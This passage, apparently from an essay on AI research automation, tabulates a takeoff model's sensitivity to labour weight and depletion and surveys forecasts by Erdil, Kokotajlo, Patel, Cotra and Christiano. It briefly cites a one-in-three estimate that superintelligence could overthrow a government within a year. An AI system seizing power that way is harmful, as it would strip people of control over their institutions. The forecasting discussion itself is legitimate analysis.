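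The median values correspond to a λ of 0.6, a β of 0.25 and a labour weight of 0.5. Changing the weight alters r, p and the jump in speed on the first day. For a weight of 0.5, Davidson and Houlden's formula gives a jump of about 15, which they cut to 8 to be cautious. The table's figures for other weights include the same proportional cut.

| Diagnosis | Initial speed-up of software | r with compute fixed | Progress in the first year | Time to make three years' progress |
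|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median values (labour's weight 0.5) | 8 | 1.2 | 4.4 years | 7 months |
| Compute matters more (labour's weight 0.3) | 2.7 | 0.72 | 1.1 years | 5.4 years |
| Labour matters more (labour's weight 0.7) | 24 | 1.68 | 8.8 years | 5 weeks |
| Stronger depletion (β doubled to 0.5) | 8 | 0.6 | 1.5 years | 12 years |

A labour weight of 0.3 is close to staff's share of costs in the recent accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai. If only the labour weight changes to 0.3, a takeoff that would have compressed more than four years of progress into one becomes progress at roughly the ordinary pace. Full automation of research would then do little more than offset the loss of growth in training compute. Progress would be faster if new chips kept arriving, but the chips would account for the extra speed.

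Comparing the second and fourth rows shows that depletion allows a much faster start, because nothing stops the new researchers from working, but later progress is far slower. Observers who saw only the first few weeks might badly misjudge the long-run pace.

The published model can't represent strong complements, but the same equation can. At σ = 0.5 with equal weights, unlimited labour only doubles research effort, which at λ = 0.6 makes software progress 1.5 times as fast. Depletion then slows progress, and the first year brings only about half a year's worth.

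The top of this range is about 17 times the bottom, even though the AI researchers are equally able at both ends.

### What forecasters assume

Published expert views now cover most of that range. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Dwarkesh Patel hosted in November 2026, the Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil put the chance of a software explosion in the next three years at 10% to 20%. Erdil, who led the work on Stockfish and other software described earlier, doubts that a fixed pool of compute and data could sustain the feedback loop through many orders of magnitude. This doubt is based more on compute, data and depletion than on how clever AI will become. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so labour also stays scarce for much longer in this forecast.

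Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project disagreed and put the chance above 50%. He thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027, and expects progress to then accelerate greatly and present weaknesses, such as the amount of data models need, to disappear fairly quickly. Erdil treats the supply of data as part of the fixed pool, while Kokotajlo treats the need for so much data as another problem for automated researchers to solve. Both agreed that their probabilities did not differ hugely.

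Patel has moved towards Kokotajlo's side. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) predicts AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Patel argues that AI research resembles the parts of mathematics where AI has advanced fastest, because labs can check results and many easy discoveries remain for a persistent searcher who knows many fields. For example, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier than they did. If so, the limit at the time was how quickly people combined known ideas. The analogy is weakest on compute, because checking a training method at frontier scale can take a large part of a lab's chips, while checking a proof takes very little compute.

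The shortest forecasts assume that the present acceleration will compound. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if it does, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Since the explosion condition concerns whether gains compound, this assumes that the loop is already above its threshold or soon will be. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gives a one-in-three chance that within a year superintelligence could be powerful enough to overthrow the government, according to Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). A year is too short to build many new chip factories, so most of the gain in such a forecast would have to come from software.

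Several of these views changed because of METR's findings. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029, meaning roughly that a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the best human team without AI. Lifland and colleagues now all expect this in 2027, unless labs deliberately slow down. They note that a 1.7-fold speedup from AI is five months ahead of their original scenario. By contrast, in a METR pilot study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and forecasters with strong records gave 8%.

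The new evidence is more relevant to when research will be automated than to what happens afterwards. A twofold speed-up shows that AI labour is useful at today's ratio of researchers to chips. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about what happens at a ratio hundreds or thousands of times higher, which no lab has yet reached.
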